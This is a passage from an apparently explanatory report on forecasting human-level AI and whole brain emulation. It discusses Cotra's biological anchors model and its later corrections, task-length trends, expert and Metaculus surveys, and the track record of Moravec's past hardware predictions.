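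Michael Guerzhoy's reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), accepts that Perfect-vs-Chance is hard but disputes the step from there to learning human behaviour. The proof needs a learning method that works on any examples the harder problem supplies, including ones designed to have no usable pattern. Human behaviour is one source of examples, and the proof doesn't show that it is among the hard ones. I think this objection is correct and serious. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is also NP-hard, yet programs have found the exact answer for tens of thousands of cities, because real maps are not the worst case.

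Guerzhoy names two obstacles to repairing the proof. A repaired proof would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to show that human-like behaviour has the structure the proof needs. It would also have to account for the biases built into any real learning system, which make the system try some kinds of solution before others. Ingenia's method has to search among all short programs, while a real network starts out strongly biased towards certain patterns. Complexity theory alone cannot show whether those patterns suit human behaviour, because that depends on facts about people and networks.

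Children also pose a problem for the argument. They acquire human-like behaviour in a few years from a limited amount of experience. They begin with a brain that evolution has shaped, but the genome holds only about 750 megabytes of information, and that head start is evidently enough to make the problem manageable. A defender can answer that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find this head start and that engineers may not be able to find it. That is a fair point about difficulty, but it is no longer a mathematical proof.

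Current systems are evidence against the broadest reading of the theorem. A language model picks the next word from tens of thousands of possibilities and is right far more often than chance, so at least this part of human behaviour can be learned to the standard that Ingenia has to meet. No finite set of successes can refute the theorem itself, because it describes what happens as situations grow without limit. The proofs of October 2026 do not bear on the theorem. Hardly any person could have produced them, so they are poor evidence of human-like thought, but a machine does not have to think like a person to do a person's job. The theorem also covers only learning from behaviour, so it would not rule out an emulation built by mapping a brain.

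## Forecasting models that turn brain estimates into dates

The forecasts of 100 trillion parameters treated size as the goal. Other forecasters use the brain only as a reference for estimating how much computation it would take to train a machine that can do people's work, then work out when a developer could afford it. Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and others asked when computers would match the brain's speed. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy asked instead about the computation needed for training.

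In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) forecast when developers could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. TAI is defined by what it does, and it would have to do more than match one ordinary person.

### Six guesses at the training computation

Nobody knew how many FLOPs it would take to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020. Cotra therefore made six guesses, each tied to a quantity from biology that she called a biological anchor, and weighted each guess by how likely she thought it was to be right.

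| Anchor | What sets the amount | Median (FLOPs) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One person's brain activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | A brain-sized network that learns from tries of about 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | A brain-sized network that learns from tries of about 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
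| Long-horizon network | A brain-sized network that learns from tries of about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | The nervous systems of all animals since neurons appeared | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor suggests | – | 10% |

For the lifetime anchor, Cotra started from a brain speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, taken from Carlsmith's work. Over 32 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, that comes to 10²⁴ FLOPs. She multiplied this by 1,000 because artificial networks learned much less efficiently than people. For example, AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game *StarCraft*, had practised for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes.

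Cotra also reasoned that if a cheap training run could produce transformative AI, some company would already have done it. Training AlphaStar had taken about 10²³ FLOPs and cost around $1 million. She ruled out training requirements below that level and lowered the probability of those up to 10²⁷, which moved the lifetime median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode worm, with a nervous system performing 10,000 FLOP/s. With 10²¹ such animals alive at any time, their nervous systems together performed 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Nervous systems have existed for roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, so the total is 10⁴¹ FLOPs. Some later summaries give other figures, including 10⁴⁵. She thought it very likely that this much computation would be enough, since neural networks had learned to recognise objects and control movement with a tiny fraction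 of what evolution used.

The three network anchors receive 65% of the weight. For these, Cotra assumed a network that needs 10¹⁶ FLOPs to process what a person takes in during one second. This is ten times the estimate for the brain, in case engineers' designs are less efficient than evolution's. Cotra inferred from the usual ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks that it would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, close to the brain's number of synapses.

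Training computation is the computation per second of experience, multiplied by the length of a try in seconds and the number of tries. The length of a try, which Cotra calls the effective horizon, is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change made the network better or worse. It is very short for a network that predicts the next word, but might be months for one that learns to run research projects. Larger networks also need more tries. In Cotra's formula, doubling the number of parameters increases the number of tries by about 74%.

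For the medium-horizon anchor, each try lasts about 3.2 × 10⁴ seconds and uses 3.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. The median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOPs is therefore enough for about 10¹⁴ tries, or one for every three parameters.

Cotra was most uncertain about the length of a try. Evolution selected people partly for their ability to learn new skills over months or years, and a network might need tries that long to acquire the same ability. But people can reward the network for good steps along the way, long tasks often break down into short ones, and skills learned on short tasks may carry over to longer ones. Choosing a year instead of half a minute changes the median by a factor of ten million.

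The genome anchor uses the same formula with only 750 million parameters, on the theory that evolution searched through compact genomes rather than every possible brain. Cotra doubted this anchor. A mouse's genome is about as large as a person's, so by the same reasoning a few million dollars should have been enough to train a network that learns a new video game in an hour, but no such network existed.

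### From computation to a date

The rest of the model estimates how much computation the best-funded developer could buy each year. It starts in 2025 with a $1 billion training run, which buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOPs at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs per dollar. Spending then doubles every 2 years until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's GDP, and the price of computation halves every 2.5 years. Better algorithms halve the computation required every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor.

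Together, these trends determine when an anchor comes within reach. For the medium-horizon network, spending grows 1.41-fold a year, computation per dollar 1.32-fold, and algorithmic efficiency 1.41-fold, for a combined 2.6-fold. The run available in 2025 falls short of the anchor's median by a factor of 75 million. At the combined growth rate, that gap closes in about 19 years, or in 2044.

The full model gives a later date because it limits how far each trend can go and puts 35% of its weight on possibilities that need more computation than the medium-horizon network. Epoch AI reports that the model gives an 8% chance that transformative AI is affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

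Despite the name "biological anchors", the forecast date is not very sensitive to the estimate of the brain's speed. A tenfold increase in that estimate raises the training computation about a hundredfold, because a faster brain implies a network that takes more computation to run and has more parameters to train. Carlsmith's range runs from a hundredth of his best guess to a hundred times it, so using either end instead of the best guess changes the training computation by a factor of 10,000. That moves the date by about seven years at 3.6-fold growth a year, and by less than four at 10.7-fold growth.

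Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, argues in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the model is useful more for setting limits on dates than for predicting them, though he agrees with most of the specific criticisms of it. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he lists ways the model could err. Its estimates could be too early if computing power is not the main obstacle, for instance because nobody can give AI enough tries at a task like scientific research. They could be too late if AI that is not yet transformative earns enough money, or helps researchers enough, to speed up AI development.

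### The test against later data

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, built that second possibility into a successor model in 2023. The model's central measure is effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by software quality, so one FLOP with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. As effective compute grows, AI takes over a larger share of tasks, including the research that improves chips and algorithms. Davidson guessed that going from 1% of tasks to 20% would take 100 times more effective compute, and going from 20% to all of them another 10,000 times. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, going from 20% to all tasks takes about three years in the model. The model moved the median date for human-level AI from 2053 to 2043.

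In 2025 John Crox replaced Davidson's growth rates with Epoch AI's measurements. Drawing on this work, the blogger Scott Alexander writes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, while the measured rate was 10.7-fold. The gap in effective compute between GPT-3 and a transformative system was about a trillionfold, which would take about 22 years to close at the expected rate and about 12 at the measured rate.

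The table shows when each anchor's median would come within reach at these two rates, starting from about 10²³ FLOPs for GPT-3 in 2020.

| Anchor | Year at 3.6-fold growth | Year at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short-horizon network | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2039 | 2030 |
| Medium-horizon network | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long-horizon network | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

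The dates in the middle column are earlier than Cotra's because they assume a constant growth rate, while her model includes limits and slower growth after 2025. The dates in the last column are probably too early for the larger anchors. Crox expects physical computation to keep growing at its recent pace only until around 2030, after which each new generation of data centres would cost a developer hundreds of billions of dollars. On this trend, the largest training runs passed the lifetime median around 2025, and no transformative AI has followed, which supports the low weight Cotra gave that anchor.

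Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra and Davidson put it at about 30% a year, while Epoch AI measured about 200%. Correcting that rate alone shortens the 22 years to about 13, compared with 18 when only the growth in physical computation is corrected.

Cotra had said that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had spent least time on. In her main source, the computation needed to match AlexNet, the best image-classifying program of 2012, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. It halved about every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise a system that nobody has built. Without that adjustment, the 22 years would have been about 18. The rest of the error came from the choice of task. Alexander explains that measured progress can differ tenfold between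 an easy task, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and a hard one at the frontier.

Alexander writes that Epoch AI's numbers move the date in Davidson's model to 2030, but Crox's own calculation attributes only about half of the change to them. Epoch AI's measured growth rates moved the date for automating the whole economy from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change came from a judgment that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of the work of AI research, within a plausible range of 1% to 10%. On Davidson's scale, that lowered the effective compute required for full automation from 10³⁶ FLOPs to 2 × 10³². Together, the two changes gave late 2028. Crox's average over several scenarios, which allow for slower growth, was 2030. His most aggressive scenario put full automation in 2026, and his most conservative in 2035.

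The corrected date is therefore partly a measurement and partly an informed guess. The guess has little to do with brains, because Crox set the requirement by asking how much work existing systems could do.

*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's other inputs with the answers that superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, gave in a 2022 tournament. They expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, and spending to double only every 8.4 years. With their inputs, the chance that transformative AI is affordable by 2050 falls from about 46% to about 20%. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, cost about $400 million to train, less than half of Cotra's $1 billion but more than ten times the superforecasters' figure. They came closer on algorithms, expecting the computation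 needed to halve every 1.6 years, but Epoch AI's measurement implies a halving about every eight months.

Cotra and the superforecasters were both too pessimistic about chip prices. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* cites an Epoch AI estimate of 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs per dollar for the best chips, which is ten times Cotra's 2020 assumption for 2025 and six times the superforecasters' forecast. Cotra had raised her figure to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ by 2022. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), she wrote that she had previously estimated about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036, with a median date of about 2050. She moved the median to 2040.

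### Which criticisms held up

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the approach. He argued that the computation a brain or a species used is a very poor guide to what an unknown AI design will need, and that nobody can get a good number by averaging guesses about something they don't understand. He also expected new methods to make the forecast wrong. If existing methods would succeed only in the 2050s, researchers would have decades to find better ones, so the true date should be earlier.

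Yudkowsky was right that the date was too late, but whether he was right about the reason is still disputed. Alexander thinks the new methods have not appeared and that progress came mainly from more computation and steadily better algorithms, as Cotra had assumed. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) replies that test-time compute was the kind of change Yudkowsky meant. Since 2024, developers have improved answers by letting a model do much more computation on each question, so its abilities no longer depend on training alone. A commenter on that reply objected that this soon costs more than hiring a person and cannot replace many orders of magnitude of training. Test-time compute brought real gains, but they seem too small to explain most of Cotra's error, and the algorithmic trend accounts for that error without them.

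The reply's stronger point is that averaging helps when several estimates are rough versions of the same truth, because their errors tend to cancel, but not when an estimate has no connection to the answer. Most of the computation in the evolution anchor takes place in worms that had no part in human evolution. Alexander answers that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so a model with only the medium-horizon network would give nearly the same date. That shows the odd anchors had little effect on the date, but it is not evidence that the medium-horizon estimate is right, which nobody can check until a transformative system exists.

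Alexander also argues that AI systems have ruled out the anchor based on seconds, since they can now do tasks that take people hours. But the length of a task is different from the length of a try in training. A language model learns mostly by predicting the next word, which is a very short try, yet it can complete long tasks. If anything, its success is evidence for that anchor, because it suggests that skills learned in short tries carry over to long tasks.

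Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, argued that the model's complexity hid a simple assumption, that computation would keep getting cheaper. Given enough time, this would make even a rerun of evolution affordable. The assumption has mattered little so far, because most of the progress has not depended on chip prices continuing to fall for decades. Nostalgebraist also pointed out, almost as an aside, that the forecast of progress in algorithms relied on one paper about image classifiers, which turned out to be the model's most important flaw.

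Marius Hobbhahn, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, had two more years of data than Cotra and predicted that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. He also thought the model overconfident, because it treated the rates at which algorithms improve and computation gets cheaper as single numbers. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* makes the same objection and quotes Cotra's warning that these numbers were much more tentative than her distributions for the anchors. The objection is right, because the model spread its uncertainty over eighteen orders of magnitude of training computation but included almost none in the growth rates. Rates from 2.5-fold to 12-fold a year would have put the twelve orders of magnitude between 11 and 30 years away.

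### Dates for a working copy of a brain

None of these calculations gives a date for brain emulation. An emulation gets its abilities from the brain it copies, so it needs no training run. Building one requires a sufficiently detailed scan, an understanding of how neurons and synapses behave, and a computer able to run the emulation.

Anders Sandberg turned these requirements into a probability model in a 2014 working paper, six years after the roadmap he wrote with Bostrom. The model draws many random futures, each with its own dates for the necessary computers, scanning methods and neuroscience, and gives a 50% chance of a human emulation by about 2064. An emulation needs all three, so its date is later than the typical date for any one of them. If three independent requirements each had a 50% chance of being ready by 2050, the chance that all three were ready would be only 12.5%. For that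 chance to reach 50%, each requirement would need a chance of about 79%. Sandberg could base the computer dates on trends, but he had to rely on judgment for the neuroscience.

The 2026 LessWrong post that estimated the cost of scanning a human brain splits the problem into scanning a particular brain and "functionalization", which means working out the rules by which each type of neuron responds to its inputs and changes over time. Scanning is a very large industrial job whose cost people can estimate. Functionalization is harder to estimate because the rules operate on very different timescales. Neuroscientists understand a neuron's millisecond-by-millisecond responses fairly well, but they know much less about the changes that happen over hours, when learning strengthens synapses, or over weeks, when synapses form and disappear.

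Researchers could learn those slower rules by growing neurons in a dish, stimulating them and then destroying them to measure how they had changed. The post estimates that a million measurements would cost about $100 million and that 100 million measurements would cost $5–10 billion, perhaps more than the scanning. Nobody knows how many are necessary. But researchers might have to pay for them only once, because people probably differ mostly in their wiring, not in these rules.

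The finished emulation would then need 10,000 to 40,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips to run at the speed of a living brain, mainly because its synapses take up so much memory. The calculations are rough, and the post's author made many of them with an AI model's help, but they show that the supply of computers is not the main obstacle.

The post expects human-level AI within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10, well before anyone emulates a human brain. Even with that AI's help, it estimates that an emulation would take at least another six months, and probably more than a year, because neurons take months to mature in a dish, tissue takes weeks to prepare, and careful researchers would test the whole process on mice before destroying a human brain. The emulation date therefore depends partly on when human-level AI arrives, but the AI forecasts don't depend on emulation.

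### What current forecasts use instead of the brain

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces its approach back to Moravec and Kurzweil through Cotra and Davidson. But the most influential recent forecasts measure the distance to human ability by the performance of AI systems rather than by the computation in a brain.

In April 2025 the same group forecast when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* describes the simpler of the group's methods, which extends a trend measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures how long people take to complete a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which each AI system succeeds 50% of the time.

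Suppose a system can do tasks that take a person 8 hours, and a superhuman coder needs to do tasks of about 170 hours, roughly a working month. Task length would then have to double 4.4 times, which would take about a year and a half if it doubles every four months and about two and a half years if it doubles every seven. Raising the requirement to six months of work adds only about 2.6 doublings. As in Cotra's model, an error in the growth rate matters more than a fairly large error in the target. After criticism from the blogger titotal, the group acknowledged one error in its model, and correcting it moved the median by about nine months.

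Anyone can compare this method's trend with new systems every few months. But unlike the brain estimates, the method relies on a test that can run out of hard questions. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) reports that METR's original set of tasks has mostly saturated, meaning the best systems complete too many of them for the set to measure their limits. Coding tasks with clear answers may also be a poor guide to research, where the models still judge new ideas badly.

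Forecasters have therefore turned to how much AI speeds up AI research, the feedback that Davidson modelled. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineers at the leading companies about 1.6 times as fast, but overall progress only about 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The engineering figure can also mislead, because engineering is only one part of the researchers' work, experiments need chips too, and better algorithms account for only some of the progress.

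Current forecasts give much earlier dates than Cotra's. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that models based on computation had central estimates in the 2030s. Some credible forecasters, including leaders of the top AI companies, expected human-level AI within one to four years. Sarma and colleagues regard how much AI speeds up AI research as the indicator most relevant to rapid gains in ability. They want the companies to measure it in a standard way, because outsiders can only infer it from indirect signs.

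They also found that the field has almost no forecasts whose outcomes are known, and too little independent testing of its most influential models. Cotra's forecast could go uncorrected for years because its median was three decades away, but forecasts of one to four years will be tested much sooner.

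## Surveys: when experts expect it

Forecasting models like Cotra's and Sandberg's need inputs that someone has to guess. Surveys instead collect people's direct estimates of the date. Recent surveys and forecasting platforms give median dates from 2030 to 2125, and much of that gap arises because some questions are about machines that can do people's work, while others are about a working copy of a brain.

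### The survey of 312 neuroscientists

For *What are memories made of?* (2025), Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. The survey was mainly about how brains store long-term memories, and the questions about emulation came in the fifth of its six parts.

They approached two groups. The first had published on engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in the brain, and 33 of the 273 people reached replied (12.1%). The second had abstracts in the 2022 to 2024 programmes of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience, and 279 of the 3,830 people reached replied (7.3%). About nine-tenths of the sample therefore comes from one conference. In total, 230 people answered all the mandatory questions. Everyone who finished received a gift card, worth $75 in the first group and $20 in the second.

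The researchers defined a whole brain emulation as a digital version of a brain that replicates its internal causal structure. The match has to be so close that its behaviour would be "indistinguishable from the biological version on which it was based". Participants gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated at least one worm (*C. elegans*), one mouse and one person. These are the median answers:

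| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

Participants had to pick the nearest year from a list (2025, 2035, 2045, 2055, 2065, 2075, 2085, 2095, 2125, 2150 and 2200) or choose "never". Anyone who expected a human emulation between 2110 and 2137 should have picked 2125, so the median is less exact than it looks. The 90% figure is even less exact, because 2200 covered every date from 2175 onwards. The median answers for the worm are one step apart on the list, the smallest gap it allowed.

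The low response rate could skew the results if the people who ignored the invitation think differently from those who answered. The invitation mentioned only a survey on the neuroscience of memory, so people probably did not respond out of enthusiasm for emulation. Those who stopped partway did not differ significantly from those who finished in age, education, publications or type of research, but that comparison leaves out the 92% who never replied.

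The strict definition probably pushes the dates later. A model that reproduced most of a person's behaviour but lacked some memories would not count, even if it met the minimum criteria that Zanichelli and colleagues set for an emulation. Some participants commented that they were unsure what counted as an emulation, so the dates may not all refer to the same event. Only 10.3% of participants put the chance that anyone would ever emulate a human brain below 10%.

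### What they thought researchers would have to measure

Most respondents (70.5%) agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, not of molecular details. That seems to favour building an emulation from a connectome, but a majority also said that recovering a memory from a static snapshot of a brain would require the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules. The only detail a majority ruled out was at the level of atoms or below. The two answers are compatible because a synapse's strength depends partly on its receptors, which electron microscopes mostly miss.

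Many respondents doubted that any snapshot would be enough. About 46% agreed that someone could in principle read a specific memory from one, and 32% disagreed. When asked what else might be necessary, 46.5% chose recordings of changing neural activity.

The experts' median estimate of the chance that a preserved brain could in theory yield an accurate emulation was 40% if the only recordings came from other members of the species, and 62% if researchers had also recorded the same animal's cells. Nobody yet knows how to record every neuron in a mammal's brain, so the lower figure is more relevant for people.

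These probabilities are hard to reconcile with the dates. The median respondent gave a 62% chance that emulation was possible even in theory with a complete structural map and recordings, yet was 90% confident that a human emulation would exist by 2200. Some may have had another route to emulation in mind, but it seems at least as likely that people answered the two questions without comparing their answers.

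### Other estimates for copying a brain

People who work on emulation expect it sooner. The Allen Institute reported in May 2026 that scientists thought full emulations of the zebrafish and fruit fly brains could be three to eight years away, and a human one a few decades away. That would put the fly in 2034 at the latest, 11 years before the surveyed neuroscientists' median date for the much simpler worm. Part of the difference may be that emulation researchers use looser criteria. The two groups also hardly overlap, since Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. These researchers know the obstacles best, but they probably would not have chosen the field if they thought it hopeless.

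Navarro-Peña, Arrondo and colleagues (2026) report a much larger survey in *Divergent philosophical commitments in neuroscience*. They emailed more than 280,000 researchers in 2025 and analysed answers from 2,657. Only 21.85% agreed that advances in neuroscience will achieve "mental uploading", the transfer of a person's mental activity to a synthetic device. Navarro-Peña and colleagues contrast this with the 62% in the earlier survey and call their own respondents more conservative, but the two numbers measure different things. The 62% is a typical respondent's estimate of the probability under ideal conditions, while the 21.85% is the share of respondents who agreed that uploading will happen. Someone who thought uploading had a 40% chance would have good reason to disagree. The response rate was also only 1.39%, and the question gave no date.

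Members of the public on the forecasting website Metaculus give an earlier date than the neuroscientists. In 2025, 173 people had answered its question *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019), and their median was November 2073. The forecast is very uncertain, with its middle half running from 2042 to 2207.

Metaculus forecasters are much surer about the order of events. In *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016), 434 of them gave a 1% chance that emulation would produce human-level AI before any other method did. The rules, given in *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI*, require an emulated person who is functioning, lasting and sane, and void the question if neither emulation nor another method produces human-level AI before 2060.

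These forecasters also don't expect human-level AI to bring emulation quickly. On Metaculus in 2026, 85 people gave a 4.5% chance that mind uploading would happen within five years of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. The LessWrong post on whole brain emulation estimated that the same step would take at least six months, and probably more than a year. That estimate was for how long the work would take if people wanted to do it, whereas the forecasters also had to consider whether anyone would do it.

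### Dates for human-level AI

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in October 2023. The respondents were 2,778 people who had recently published in leading AI venues, about 15% of those invited.

The researchers asked about human-level AI in two ways. One group forecast "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A smaller group forecast "full automation of labor", when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. Both definitions are stricter than Carlsmith's standard of one ordinary brain, which sets no limit on cost.

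A more recent survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, questions AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and superforecasters every month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May 2026. The survey defines AGI as a commercial system that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming they do agree by then, the median forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

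The 2050 date assumes that it happens this century, but there is a 20% chance that it doesn't. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which by simple interpolation is around 2057.

In the second half of 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus for the first general AI system was November 2030. The question's definition, reproduced in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, requires a single system to pass several tests, including a two-hour conversation, with images and audio, in which human judges try to expose it as a machine.

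| Who answered | Asked in | What has to exist | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus forecasters | 2026 | One AI system that passes a set of tests | 2030 |
| Superforecasters on the panel | 2026 | AI that beats most professionals at non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 |
| Experts on the panel | 2026 | AI that beats most professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
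| Metaculus forecasters | 2025 | A full emulation of a human brain | 2073 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | 2116 |
| Neuroscientists | 2024 | An emulation indistinguishable from one person's brain | 2125 |

### What the wording changes

The 69-year gap between the AI researchers' two dates is hard to explain by any real difference between the events, because an occupation is a collection of tasks, and machines that could do every task could do every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap but mention two differences in how the questions were asked. Only the people asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first had to estimate when four particular jobs would be automated, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking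 about the hardest case may well have made their dates later.

A smaller change in how the question was asked also affected the dates. Half of the participants were given fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave a probability for each. The other half were given probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and gave a year for each. On the question about tasks, the first group reached 50% after 34 years and the second after 17. The published date of 2047 combines the two. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues used only fixed probabilities, which produced earlier dates than fixed years in all three of the AI surveys. If the same effect holds for neuroscientists, using fixed years would have moved their date for human emulation beyond 2125.

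The panel's AGI question is complicated for a different reason: it asks about the panel's future opinion. A member who expects AGI in 2045 but thinks colleagues will need five years to accept it should answer 2050. The institute uses such questions because it can score them later, but they are easy to misread. In an earlier one, members estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a given scenario, such as rapid progress. The institute first presented the average answers as the chances of each scenario, but someone certain that progress would be slow might still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid.

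titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, argued that many members had probably misread the question too, because it was long and didn't remind them what they were estimating. The institute corrected its report but maintained that the main findings stood.

### How the dates have moved

Grace and colleagues had asked nearly the same questions in 2022, and Grace had run a similar survey in 2016. The predicted date for machines that can do every task was 2061 in the first survey, 2060 in the second and 2047 in the third. The predicted date for every occupation moved from 2136 to 2164, then to 2116. The 2023 survey covered more conferences, but participants from the original two conferences gave similar answers, so the change is probably real. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys.

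Over the same period, predictions for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. The predicted date for "every task" moved by 13 years in one eventful year, perhaps because people can compare a specific task with what machines do now but have little to compare "every task" with.

Sarma and colleagues note that the 2023 survey was still the latest large one in early 2026, so its forecast of 2047 was made before most of the systems described earlier. Forecasting platforms update continuously, and their dates have moved further. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts under Metaculus's definitions fell from about 50 years away to about five by 2025. The date has changed little since. The median for Metaculus's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030 in early 2025, and the 2026 figure is only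 seven months later.

FutureSearch (2026) compared the dates predicted by well-known forecasters and found that most moved them earlier between 2023 and 2025, but several moved them later during 2025. Everyone who changed a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

### Whether expertise changes the answer

Among the neuroscientists, engram specialists gave a median 30% chance that someone could decode a memory from a preserved brain, compared with 50% for the conference group. There were so few specialists that the difference could easily be chance. The overall median was 41%, but answers clustered near 10% and 75%. Participants' familiarity with memory research, preservation or neural modelling did not significantly predict their answers. These comparisons are about decoding a memory, so they are only indirect evidence about the dates.

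AI forecasts show a similar pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, and industry and policy professionals, and few between experts and superforecasters. Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% of a US government tournament on geopolitical events rather than AI, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

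Forecasts seem to depend more on who chooses to take part than on profession. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 for AI that beats people at every cognitive task, based on forecasters who had volunteered for its previous exercise. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus also attracts people who are unusually interested in AI. The article describes 33 superforecasters who in 2022 gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. In 2023 Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters who had studied AI much more closely, gave about a 28% chance by 2030. Some of that difference may be due to the release of ChatGPT between the two forecasts.

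AI researchers know the technology but have seldom studied when it will advance. Only 7.6% of the participants in Grace and colleagues' survey had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Collectively, they expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's models solved one such problem three years after the survey, when they proved the local smoothing conjecture.

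The panel has also underestimated the speed of progress in forecasts that can already be checked. For a benchmark of hard programming problems, the median expert predicted that the best system would score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the problems soon after the survey closed. Later sets may be harder, and programming is only one of many kinds of work in the panel's definition of AGI. Still, the score came almost five years earlier than the median expert predicted, which is a reason to suspect that the panel's date of 2050 is too late.

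## Past predictions and how they turned out

Almost all the dates in those surveys are still in the future, so nobody can say yet which respondents were right. Four well-known forecasters made predictions long enough ago to be at least partly judged: Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University; Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author; Dharmendra Modha, who led IBM's work on brain-inspired computing; and Henry Markram, who started the Blue Brain Project. Predictions about hardware, brain science and the abilities of AI should be judged separately, because a forecaster can be right about the price of computers and wrong about how quickly neuroscientists will understand the brain.

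### Moravec's retina

Moravec spent the early 1970s working on robot vision with a mainframe that was far too slow for the job. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI, thought existing computers were fast enough and only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec disagreed and tried to estimate how fast a computer must be to do what a brain does. His estimates rose over the years, and the machine he had in mind changed from one built as a national project to a home computer.

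| Forecast made in | Operations per second | Machine | Expected | Speed reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked chips, with an effort like the Apollo programme | About 1984 | Nobody tried |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer, with the effort that weapons laboratories made | Late 1990s | 1996 |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | A $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 | 2004 |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | A $1,000 personal computer | By 2030 | About 2017 |
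| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 personal computer | Before 2030 | About 2025 |

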